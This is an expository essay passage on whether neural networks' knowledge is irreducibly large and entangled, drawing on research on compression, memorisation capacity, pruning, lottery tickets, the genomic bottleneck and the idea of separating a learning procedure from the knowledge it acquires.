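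To check that the mechanism could work, they built an artificial task out of 500 small puzzles, some far more common than others. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of how common it was, while the average loss fell smoothly. Because this task was built from separate puzzles, it couldn't show whether real text also divides into pieces. To test that, they took 10,000 predictions by the smallest Pythia model and grouped those that would push its parameters in similar directions. Many groups showed a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, and the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2. The result is compatible with the theory, but also with many other theories.

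*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps. Other theories explain the same power laws without assuming any separate pieces. The long tail is therefore better established than the claim that it consists of separate pieces.

The tail also concerns predicting text, which isn't the same as general competence. A system that can't guess the next digit of a stranger's telephone number has a higher loss but isn't less capable as a result. How much of the tail a system needs depends on what people expect of it. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article on the website AI Frontiers, that the rare cases matter most for safety because risks often arise where no simple rule gives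 the right answer. If they are right, a system that people can rely on needs more of the tail than one that is right most of the time.

### From needed detail to a long description

If an AI system needs many arbitrary facts, a full description of its knowledge must be long. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the founding year of an institution as an example of such a fact. If the year lies somewhere between 1500 and 2025, stating it takes about nine bits in any language, and knowing other facts doesn't shorten it much. Li also cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take a model with about a trillion parameters.

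The step is less secure for skills, because a skill may be long in one kind of description and short in another. The mathematician Karl Weierstrass defined an unbroken curve so jagged that it has no slope at any point. Matching the curve more and more closely with polynomials takes more and more terms, yet its exact formula fits on one line. When people fail to find a short description, they may have tried the wrong kind. This weakens a remark that Hendrycks and Hiscott quote from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago. People's failure to find such rules, like the failure of expert systems, is evidence only about rules that people can think of for themselves.

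Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters. That figure is dated, since it reflects what compression methods could do by 2019. A person could read 100,000 parameters in about 28 hours, at one a second, but would learn nothing about how to recognise a cat, which is a point Lillicrap and Kording emphasise themselves. They say much the same of the far simpler networks that recognise handwritten digits. The obstacle there is comprehensibility, because those networks are already small.

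Two of their other claims have also dated. They wrote that nobody could offer an intermediate language for describing trained networks, and that studying the inside of a network was far from helping practitioners improve its performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott are sceptical about explaining networks through their circuits, yet they report using patterns of activity inside models to make them more honest and more resistant to attack, and to remove their knowledge of dangerous subjects. This is a practical use of knowing what is inside a network, though it doesn't provide a complete language for describing one.

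### Sutton on the contents of minds

Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), reaches a similar view of size from the history of AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers began by building in what they knew about the subject. Each time, general methods that used far more computation eventually overtook this approach. Sutton concludes that "the actual contents of minds are tremendously, irredeemably complex". He wants researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, which he considers part of an endlessly complex outside world. He wants them to build in only "meta-methods", which can find and capture this complexity for themselves.

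His history supports the advice about what to build in, but it gives much less support to the claim about what minds contain, because it again concerns only what people could write by hand. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 is also a poor example of a mind with irreducibly large contents, because it won through massive search where a human player would have relied on knowledge.

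Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, in which a network applies the same small calculation at every position in a picture. This builds in the simple fact that a cat on the left of a picture looks much like a cat on the right. So some of what a vision system has to know is simple, even if most of it isn't.

Sutton has since defended what he calls the "big world hypothesis". Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises it as the claim that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If that is right, any system holds only a small selection of the world's detail, and the size of its knowledge depends on how good an approximation it needs rather than on the size of the world.

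### What a person can understand

Lillicrap and Kording defend only one half of the premise about human understanding, the demand for brevity. They say that anything they would call meaningful understanding has so far required a compact description. Their reason is that someone who has grasped a short training program can vary it and apply it to new problems. They concede that people might one day find ways to reason about systems that have no compact description.

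Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that understanding an advanced model would mean compressing terabytes of weights into an explanation that a person could hold in mind, which would take less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. The ratio is at least a billion to one. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could presumably make the model itself far smaller. This is a convincing argument against a one-paragraph explanation of everything a model does. But engineers understand a laptop by dividing its parts among themselves, and they could do the same with a model if its parts were separable.

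A summary can also be useful without reproducing what it summarises. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the individual atoms. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend that AI researchers likewise begin with a model's large-scale properties, as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. Lillicrap and Kording had earlier argued that the comparison with a gas is misleading for brains. Atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry effects of experience going back to birth. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough model could predict something like eye movements, but they deny that any compact model could perform a task as complicated as recognising objects.

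These positions are compatible because they set different standards for how much a person has to understand. A short account of a model's tendencies could help predict its typical behaviour, just as a weather forecast is useful without describing the whole atmosphere. Such an account would miss many of the rare cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott consider most dangerous, so a person would have to understand more to rule those out.

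### Whether a large body of knowledge has to be entangled

The premises about size don't imply that the knowledge is entangled. Lillicrap and Kording describe what a network learns as a distributed pattern of weight changes that is very hard to grasp, but they don't measure how strongly its parts depend on one another. They also say that strong modularity might make a real brain easier to understand than an artificial network, so they treat modularity as something to investigate.

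Some of the best evidence that the knowledge is large comes from estimates that assume it has separate parts. Mollica and Piantadosi get their figure of 12 million bits by multiplying 40,000 words by 300 bits each, and a dictionary presents much of the same knowledge one word at a time. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible computational module. If their theory is right, a network's knowledge is a very long list of quanta, and they suggest that people might translate each one into something like code. A person could then read the knowledge in parts, although there would be far too many for one person to read them all.

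That would overstate their findings, because they assumed that the modules exist. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. They also found that the loss on most words falls at several model sizes rather than just once. If discrete pieces do exist, most predictions must therefore draw on many of them at once, so understanding each piece separately might not be enough. Their work supports the claim about size but doesn't settle whether the knowledge can be separated into modules.

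Adding knowledge to a system need not tangle all of it together, because people can build the system to keep much of its rare knowledge separate. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a main model that runs on every text and fetches a small portion of a large bank of extra parameters each time. Training activates the parameters at the deepest of the bank's four levels 65,536 times less often than those of the main model, and always on closely related texts, which protects rare facts from being overwritten by common ones. Performance rose with every increase in the size of the bank. However, people designed this separation, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces one, and a separate block of parameters may still be unreadable.

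### Facts and skills

The most serious objection to the argument is that the skills that matter most are compact, even if detailed facts can't be compressed. If so, a person might be able to understand those skills even though the whole system is enormous. Understanding how an AI system reasons doesn't require knowing every date it has memorised.

The division could be lopsided. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate 12 million bits for word meanings but only 697 bits for syntax, the knowledge of how words combine into sentences. For syntax, they took 111 textbook sentences that illustrate different constructions and calculated how many bits it takes to select the correct grouping of words in each. This leaves out whatever is needed to represent the groupings or apply them to new sentences, so it isn't the length of a grammar. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too low, syntax would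 still be a small fraction of the total.

Karpathy has proposed building AI on this division. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that language models memorise too well and that their memories probably distract them. He would like to remove the memory and keep a "cognitive core" that holds the algorithms for thought and looks up facts as needed. The facts would still take up a great deal of space, but they could be kept in an ordinary reference work that people can read.

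Li offers the best recent evidence that facts and skills compress differently. Researchers had found that models' capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, so a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion in 2023 on standard tests. Li tested whether the same holds for obscure facts. He wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, leaving out any whose answers a model could derive, and compared 100 models with known release dates. If facts compressed as skills do, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. He measured a rise of 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

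*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a controlled experiment. A looped model passes its data through the same layers several times, so it does more computation without adding parameters. The extra passes did not let the model store any more facts.

Li's result is the work of one researcher at a company, who chose the questions because their answers resist compression. It therefore shows that such facts take up space, but not what share of a useful system's knowledge they make up. His explanation also divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, skills and language, and adds them together. This assumes that the three are separable, but the objection depends partly on showing that they are.

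In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that knowledge is hard to separate from intelligence. He thought that a version of himself that was equally clever but knew far less would make foolish decisions. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that access to knowledge can also depend on reasoning. Language models recalled some facts stored in their parameters only when they reasoned before answering. In some tests, reasoning nearly doubled the rate at which at least one of several attempts was correct.

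AlphaZero is a harder case for the objection, because nearly everything it knows is skill. It doesn't store facts such as founding years, yet its weights still take up megabytes, which is more than a person could read and understand directly. Removing the facts from a language model might leave something similar on a larger scale. The LessWrong forum page *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits* quotes a description of the cognitive core as a model with a few billion parameters. That is tiny compared with a model with trillions, but reading 3 billion parameters at one a second would take about 95 years. To understand the core, a person would still have to find modules in it.

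## How far trained networks can be compressed

In 2026, contributors to an online forum about AI disagreed over whether large networks are irreducibly complex. One argued that they have to be, because a network can't predict the next word of a text without capturing the world's many details. Another replied that larger networks might do better because extra parameters give training more places to search, making it more likely to find a solution that works, and that this solution may itself be simple.

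A critic of this reply pointed out that if most of a large network only served the search, people should be able to remove most of it after training, and the removable share should rise as networks grow. The critic thought well-trained language models don't behave this way. A network that has learned one useful algorithm with some of its parameters will use the others to learn the next one, and it can always use spare parameters to memorise more text. On this view, a model that can be shrunk easily either was badly trained or lost more ability in the shrinking than its makers noticed.

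Experiments can settle the dispute about size only in the advocate's favour, because failing to shrink a network doesn't prove that no shorter description exists.

### Lottery tickets

The advocate relied on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin published in 2019. They proposed that a large network with random starting values contains a much smaller network that, if trained alone from those same values, would match the large network's accuracy in no more training steps. They called the smaller network a winning ticket.

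*One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) describes the usual way to find a winning ticket. Researchers train the full network, delete the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their starting values and train again, then repeat the process. After i rounds, 0.8^i of the weights are left, which is about 21% after seven rounds and about 1% after twenty. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* gives the example of a network for handwritten digits whose winning ticket keeps 21.1% of the weights.

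In deeper networks this procedure fails unless researchers reset the weights to the values they had after a little training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) still treats finding good tickets efficiently near the starting values as an open problem. The later reset somewhat weakens the advocate's case, because a ticket that works only after the whole network has had some training already contains something the large network learned, so it isn't just a lucky draw.

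*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that winning tickets probably exist in many kinds of network but are very hard to identify before training. Frankle has said that he no longer thinks people should research them. There is little evidence from large language models. Seven rounds of pruning take eight training runs, and the advocate conceded that the search took too much computation to be useful. The critic doubted that the hypothesis applies to language models at all.

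In *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws*, Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that a large network can shrink to a width that depends only on a power of the logarithm of its original width, and still learn in the same way. As an illustration, the base-2 logarithm of 16,384 is 14, and 14 squared is only 196. But the theorem describes how the necessary width grows as networks become very large, and it doesn't give a figure for any particular language model. The smaller network would also still have to store the same facts, so with a thousandth of the parameters, it would need to hold a thousand times as many bits in each one.

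### Guarantees that depend on short descriptions

The advocate also cited evidence that larger language models are easier to compress. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, wanted a mathematical guarantee that a language model has learned patterns that hold beyond its training text. A short description can provide one. There are few short descriptions, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if one of them fitted millions of documents without capturing a real pattern. The guarantee has the form

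error on new text ≤ error on training text + Δ × √((C + log(1/δ)) / 2m).

Here C is approximately the length of the model's description, m is the number of training documents, Δ is the range of possible errors on one document, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. A long description makes the right-hand side so large that the guarantee doesn't rule out performance as poor as random guessing. Researchers call such a guarantee vacuous.

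The description of a normally trained model is much too long. Lotfi and colleagues therefore severely restricted how training could change GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters. They fixed its random starting values and a limited set of random directions, each a change to many weights at once in fixed proportions. Training could move the network only along combinations of those directions. They also limited the change in each table of weights to the product of two much smaller tables. They could then describe the finished model by recording only how far it had moved in each direction, in coarsely rounded numbers.

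This guaranteed a loss of at most 12.12 bits per word fragment, compared with 15.62 bits for random guessing. On new text, the compressed model's actual loss was 10.53 bits, while the same network trained without restrictions had a loss of 4.35 bits. The compressed model therefore typically gave the right fragment a chance of about 1 in 1,500, compared with about 1 in 20 for the unrestricted network and 1 in 50,000 for random guessing.

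Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the compressed model often writes ungrammatical text. The forum's critic called such models barely better than random and said their compression was irrelevant to the dispute. "Barely" is inaccurate, since the model improves on guessing more than thirtyfold, although a model could achieve some of that just by learning which words are common. But the critic is right on the main point, because this short description loses most of the model's performance.

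The claim that larger models compress better also rests on small differences. The guarantee improved from 12.12 bits for the smallest model to 12.01 for one with 849 million parameters, but the best figure, 11.95, was for a model with 458 million. Lotfi and colleagues' guarantees for how often a model's top guess is right showed no steady trend with size. They tuned the larger models less thoroughly, so more tuning might improve those models' results.

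*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extends such guarantees to models with up to 70 billion parameters that write good text. It treats each word fragment as a data point, whereas Lotfi and colleagues treated each document as one. This gives far more data points, so the guarantees can hold for models with much longer descriptions.

### How much a parameter can hold

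The critic's claim that language models fill their capacity is easier to test, because researchers can measure how much a network can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings. Each string had 64 symbols from a set of 2,048, so it carried 704 bits, or 11 per symbol. The strings had no patterns that would allow a shorter description, so a model that could describe one in fewer bits must have memorised it.

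The models memorised more as the number of strings grew, until they reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters could memorise at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 strings. These models stored each parameter in 16 bits. Using 32 bits instead raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits held nothing the models had memorised.

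Other experiments give lower figures. Morris and colleagues mention that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter using artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that memorised random labels.

The answer also depends on how researchers count. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures memorization in adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a finished model. One adapter stored at least 2 bits per parameter. Another, on a different model, was trained on so many random strings that it scored zero. It had still learned something, because the average number of bits needed to describe a new random string fell from 1,068 to about 840, but the method counts only training strings that need fewer than 704 bits.

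Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise particular passages until they reach capacity. With more text, they memorise less of each passage and learn more general patterns. Large models are trained on far more text than it takes to reach that point. One model the researchers mention has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of the size of the text.

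These results fit the critic's picture of a network that uses its spare capacity. But capacity is a maximum, and measurements on random strings don't show how much of it a normal language model needs. The largest models in the random-string experiments had about 20 million parameters. If the same capacity per parameter applied at a larger scale, a model with a trillion parameters could hold up to 450 gigabytes of information. Its parameters would take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, so a model filled to capacity could in principle be compressed to less than a quarter of its stored size.

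### Rounding and pruning

Engineers already shrink trained models by rounding their parameters, a technique called quantization. According to Morris and colleagues, language models can keep much, but not all, of their usefulness with fewer than 2 bits per parameter. Storing the same models at 16 bits per parameter takes more than eight times as much space.

Pruning removes parameters altogether. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed whole layers from several open language models. They compared layers to find a block of them that seemed least necessary, cut it out, and repaired the damage with a little extra training. In some models, they could remove up to half the layers before scores on common question-answering tests fell noticeably.

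Compression results are strong evidence of waste only if the tests cover enough of what the network can do. Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, removed the smallest weights from language models and compared performance on easy and difficult tasks. The more weights they removed, the worse the models did on difficult tasks, and further training didn't undo the damage. They concluded that small weights hold knowledge that difficult tasks require. If competence depends on many rarely needed rules, a test of common questions could easily fail to detect that pruning has destroyed some of them.

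Some striking compression figures cover only a change to a network, not the network itself. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) mentions an experiment in which researchers adapted a language model with 335 million parameters to a new task by adjusting only 200 numbers, and reached 90% of the performance that full training would have given. Using those 200 numbers still requires the original 335 million parameters.

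Suppose engineers could halve a model by pruning and shrink it another eightfold by rounding, and that neither step made the other more harmful. A trillion-parameter model would then go from 2 terabytes to 125 gigabytes, with some loss of ability. That is a large saving for a company that has to run the model, but on the advocate's view, the model should compress much further if the solution inside is really small.

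### Smaller models with the same scores

People have saved more parameters by training new models than by trimming old ones. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures this with capability density, which is the size a reference model would need to match a model's score, divided by the model's actual size. The researchers estimated the needed size by training reference models of different sizes and working out how scores rise with size. For example, a model with 3 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 2.

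Xiao and colleagues found that the highest density among 29 open models doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM, released in February 2024 with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat Mistral, released about four months earlier with 7 billion. They also found that pruned models usually had a lower density than the originals, as did models made by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one.

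This is the advocate's best evidence. The older models clearly had more parameters than those scores require, and people who tried to compress them directly didn't find the savings. But Xiao and colleagues used only five tests, which cover general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. A small new model can match an old one on all five and still lack much of the old one's knowledge.

Li found no improvement over time on questions about obscure facts, and also compared how fast scores on standard tests rise among models of the same size. Scores rose by about 2 percentage points a month on a test of graduate-level science and by about 0.6 on MMLU, a broad exam that mixes knowledge with reasoning. On a test of short factual questions they rose by 0.03, though that figure comes from only ten models.

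Li found another sign that storing facts takes space. Some language models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. Among these models, the total number of parameters was a better predictor of how many facts a model could reproduce than the number used for each word. One would expect this if such models spread their facts across all their parameters.

The trend in density can't continue for long if facts take up a fixed amount of space. After three more years at the same rate, a model with 36 million parameters would match a current model with 70 billion. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 16 megabytes. That might be enough for a good deal of reasoning, but it would leave very little room for history, medicine or law.

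### Removing memorised text from a model

Facts and skills could differ in how well they compress and still be too mixed together inside a network to separate. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They worked mainly with OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, whose public training data let them check what the model had memorised.

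Merullo and colleagues' method uses curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a particular direction. Suppose a model uses one direction only to recite one passage. Moving the weights that way badly damages the recitation but has almost no effect on other text, so the average curvature over many texts is low. A direction used for general patterns matters somewhat for nearly every text, so its average curvature is higher. They estimated these averages from about 20 million word fragments.

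They first checked whether directions with low and high curvature responded differently to memorised passages and other text. In one layer, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded about 23% more strongly to memorised passages, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text. They then removed all but the high-curvature directions from the model. To test its memory, they gave it 64 tokens (word fragments) from a training passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly.

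The edited model recited far less memorised text. An earlier method, which needs examples of what to remove, was much less effective on memorised passages outside those examples. The edit also made the model worse at arithmetic and at answering factual questions from memory. It could still answer questions when it was given the facts, and its logical reasoning survived, with improvements on some reasoning tests.

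This evidence about separability partly supports the idea of a compact core of skills, since people can remove much of what a model has memorised and leave most of its reasoning intact. But the edit also damaged arithmetic, which is a skill, so a core extracted this way could follow an argument but would be bad at sums. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic, like recalling facts, depends on narrow, specialised directions in the weights.

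The experiment also bears on a forum contributor's objection that a simple solution might be spread across the whole network, so that deleting individual weights would damage it even if it was small. Merullo and colleagues ran a fairer test by removing directions that cut across many weights, and the model still lost abilities. They think memorised text is probably spread widely through the weights. Their edit reduces recitation in bulk without showing where any one passage is stored, so it does not isolate a module.

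### Shorter descriptions can be harder to read

Even if researchers found a way to compress a good language model a thousandfold, they might not understand it. Lotfi and colleagues' model has a very short description for its size, but each number in that description is a distance to move along a random direction. A random direction has no meaning of its own, and moving along it changes weights all over the network, so a person reading the numbers would learn nothing about how the model handles plurals, for example.

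Rounding doesn't help a reader much either, because the rounded network has as many weights as before and the same connections. Pruning leaves fewer connections to trace, but each remaining one may do several jobs, and a shortage of space could make this worse. Morris and colleagues mention a theory that a network starts to generalise when it can no longer memorise items one by one and has to share information between them. This sharing can produce a general rule that is easier to understand than a thousand examples, but it can also entangle items that have little to do with each other.

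The same thing happens when someone compresses a text file. A common method replaces a repeated phrase with a pointer to where it first appeared. The file gets shorter, but people can no longer read or correct it one sentence at a time. A reader would have to follow pointers back through the file to recover a single sentence, and changing an early phrase would alter every later passage that points to it.

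Shortening the description of a network sometimes also makes it clearer. A contributor to the forum noted that a language model passes through its layers only once for each word fragment, so if it has to perform an operation ten times in a row within that pass, it generally needs ten copies of the operation in its weights. A programmer would write the operation once, with an instruction to repeat it ten times. Someone who found the ten copies in a network could describe them the same way.

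People who want to understand a network, unlike people who want to store it in less space, would gladly accept a description ten times as long if they could read it in parts. Some researchers now train networks in which most weights are zero because the remaining connections are easier to trace, even though these networks are considerably less efficient.

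## The reply that only the training procedure has to be written down

Pruning, rounding and sparse training all try to make a network's contents shorter or clearer. According to the reply, people can build a capable system without that work, because they only have to write the procedure that acquires the knowledge, and that procedure is short enough for a person to understand. Someone who makes this reply can accept that the learned content is irreducibly large and even entangled, since nobody has to write or read it for the system to work.

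### Turing's child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing gave an early version of the reply in 1950, when he considered how to program a computer that could pass for a person in conversation. He guessed that the computer would need no more than a billion bits of storage. He could write about 1,000 digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would finish in about fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He thought a quicker method was desirable.

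Turing's alternative was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. He expected the first attempt to be poor, so an experimenter would have to teach one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

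Turing also saw that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can receive no more bits of information than the number of rewards and punishments. At one a second, day and night, a billion bits would take nearly 32 years. He therefore wanted other channels, such as instructions in a symbolic language. He left open how much to build into the machine at the start, and considered both the simplest possible machine and one with a complete system of logic.

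He probably underestimated the storage needed. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, and language models that converse well generally take up gigabytes. But a higher figure strengthens his case for teaching a machine rather than programming it by hand.

### Principles and data

Lillicrap and Kording draw a similar line between principles and data. The principles are everything in the training procedure except the data, plus any search method. Each fits into a few equations that a lecturer can explain. Nearly all the numbers that nobody can explain come from the data. Papers on well-known networks already document the principles and only refer readers to the data. If someone described every picture in a training set, along with its label, a listener still wouldn't grasp the whole.

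Lillicrap and Kording consider the principles more useful than the weights, since people can adapt the principles to new problems. Someone who receives only the weights of a trained image classifier can use it for little beyond the task it already does. Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

For the brain, Lillicrap and Kording use the size of the genome as an upper limit on the length of the inherited principles. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, which makes 6 billion bits or 750 megabytes. The real figure should be much lower, because DNA is highly repetitive and most of its roughly 20,000 genes probably carry no information specific to brains. Lillicrap and Kording concede that nobody knows how much the DNA outside the genes contributes.

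This is only a loose upper limit on size. Nobody could read a recipe of 6 billion bits either, so the reply works only if the brain's real principles are far shorter than that. Lillicrap and Kording hope they are but have not measured their length.

### What the genome has to contain

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a list of all the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10^15 bits. That is about 170,000 times Lillicrap and Kording's limit, so a human genome can only hold rules for wiring a brain. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has 302 neurons with about 90,000 possible connections, and its genome of some 200 million bits could hold a list of them all.

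Learning need not supply the rest, because a short rule can also produce a great deal of wiring without it. For example, "Connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most of what animals do is inborn. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth. Related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents. If Zador is right, the genome contains a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as a method of learning, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to put that knowledge there.

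The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues the opposite, that nearly all of the mind's important algorithms are learned and the inborn part is tiny by comparison. Its best evidence is an experiment from 2000 in which researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed the features of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than normal. So one learning procedure can apparently serve two senses, but the experiment doesn't measure how long a description of that procedure would be.

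Language models start from random numbers, yet they now use language better than a four-year-old, which Zador considered far out of reach in 2019. For AI, this settles part of the dispute, because it shows that a system can do without a large inheritance, at least if it is trained on vastly more words than any child hears.

Byrnes has argued that the learning part of a brain should also be the easier part to explain. An instinct might help an animal in 500 situations and harm it in 499, and then there is no simple explanation of why the animal has it. But if a circuit does something useful for learning, there should be a reason why it helps, and people should be able to write ordinary code that does the same. His example is a small group of nerve cells in crustaceans whose job is to produce a rhythm. Neuroscientists have tried for decades to understand how the cells work, without success,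 but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. The argument is plausible, though Byrnes describes it as an intuition.

### A small network that writes a larger one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability can pass through a bottleneck. They gave every unit in a large network a binary label. A second, much smaller network took the labels of two units and produced the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate all the large network's weights one pair at a time. They trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to predict the resulting weights, replaced the large network's weights with those predictions, and repeated the cycle.

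For handwritten digits, the large network had about 600,000 parameters and the small one about 2,000, a 322-fold compression. With the weights the small network supplied, the large one got 94% of digits right, compared with about 98% after ordinary training. At 1,038-fold compression it got 79%. When the researchers shuffled the weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the small network had captured more than the overall distribution of the weights. On colour photographs in ten categories, a 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% for full training and 10% for guessing.

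A follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), reports equal performance with far more compressed weights on two tasks. One is parity, or working out whether a count is odd or even. The paper concludes that a network's size may be partly independent of the difficulty of its task.

These results show that some networks have much shorter descriptions than their weights suggest, but they support the reply less than one might expect. The tasks are small, and on photographs the compression lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points. Training, not a person, produced the short description, and nobody has explained its 2,000 numbers. The description also wasn't a general method of learning. When Shuvaev and colleagues used the small network from the digit task to initialize a network for pictures of clothing, that network learned somewhat more slowly than one with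 random starting weights.

### Separating a learner from what it knows

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposes making a learner as short as possible. (MDL stands for minimum description length.) He supposes that engineers have an AI system that can write better AI systems, but don't understand how it works. They direct it to rewrite itself to be as short as possible. After studying a suitable curriculum, the new version must still pass a broad set of tests, including tests of its ability to keep learning and improving.

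Anything the new version could learn from the curriculum then doesn't need to be kept. Vocabulary would be removed, for example, because it is bulky and easy to teach, and a system without it couldn't guess it. Drexler expects detailed plans for acting on the outside world to be removed too, because they depend on particular facts that a learner doesn't need.

Engineers would then teach separate copies from material they had checked. One copy might learn to design aircraft but nothing about politics. Engineers could restart it from a saved version after each task, so it never accumulated knowledge from its work. They could also combine several specialists through narrow interfaces.

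Drexler claims that engineers could separate the ability to learn from knowledge even after the two had become entangled, and that they could do it without understanding what they discard: "Needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded." This wouldn't make the learner comprehensible, since the shortest program for a job is often hard to read. He also admits that it can be hard to judge what a system might infer from what it has been taught. A system specialized in aircraft would learn about air pressure and fuel, and could probably work out a fair amount about the planet it was on.

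Byrnes divides existing AI systems into a learning algorithm, an inference algorithm and a store of information. The learning algorithm updates the store, and the inference algorithm uses it to produce an answer. In a language model's main phase of training, the learning algorithm is gradient descent, the inference algorithm is one pass through the layers, and the store is the weights. People write the code for both algorithms, and that code also determines what form the store's contents can take, so only the contents themselves are unreadable. Byrnes expects the same division to hold in much more advanced systems, even if they search through possible plans or store their knowledge in some other form.

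Johannes Mayer, an alignment researcher, draws a more hopeful conclusion from a similar view. In *Goal*, he describes a project to model a world so that useful concepts, such as "tree", and actions, such as "grab object", can be extracted from the model. He accepts that the model would contain many unlabelled numbers, but claims that people who understood the process that builds it could restrict what gets built. For instance, they might ensure that the model never contained a detailed simulation of a dangerous mind, or that it left out human psychology. They could also make a system less capable in a controlled way by reducing how many steps ahead it searches.

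Byrnes replied that such restrictions are easy to state but don't achieve much. An algorithm that can learn that cars exist by looking at a street will learn that people exist in the same way. Limiting how far ahead a system plans helps only if someone knows how many steps a dangerous plan takes, and a dangerous plan may take fewer steps than the plan the system's makers wanted. He argued that researchers can already study these problems by assuming some form for the store and leaving its details open.

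Mayer is right that the code of a learning algorithm can guarantee certain things about a program's form. A program that never receives sound can't memorise a tune from a recording, and a search limited to ten steps stops at ten. But the restrictions Mayer most wants are about meaning. To enforce a ban on models of human psychology, someone has to recognise such a model among the unlabelled numbers, which is the problem the reply was supposed to avoid.

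### A short recipe that points to a long book

Description length gives an exact way to ask how short a training procedure really is. A program that contained the training code, all the data and the random starting numbers could repeat the training and print the finished weights. If K stands for description length, then

K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(random numbers) + c,

where c is a small constant for the instructions that join the pieces. (The computer also has to carry out its arithmetic in exactly the same way each time.) A short generator can supply the random numbers from a single starting value, called a seed, so the code and the seed together might come to a few megabytes at most. The data are another matter.

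SmolLM3, an open language model that the company Hugging Face released in 2025, has 3 billion parameters, which take up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Hugging Face trained it on about 11 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 44 terabytes of text, more than 7,000 times the size of the parameters. Even if removing repetition and compressing the rest shrank the text by nine-tenths, it would still be over 700 times the size of the parameters.

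For a model like this, the formula is true but not useful. Listing the weights takes 6 gigabytes, whereas the full recipe, which includes the training text, takes terabytes. The recipe is short only for someone who already has the text, because it can then refer to the collection without including its contents. AlphaZero's full recipe is short because it needed no such collection.

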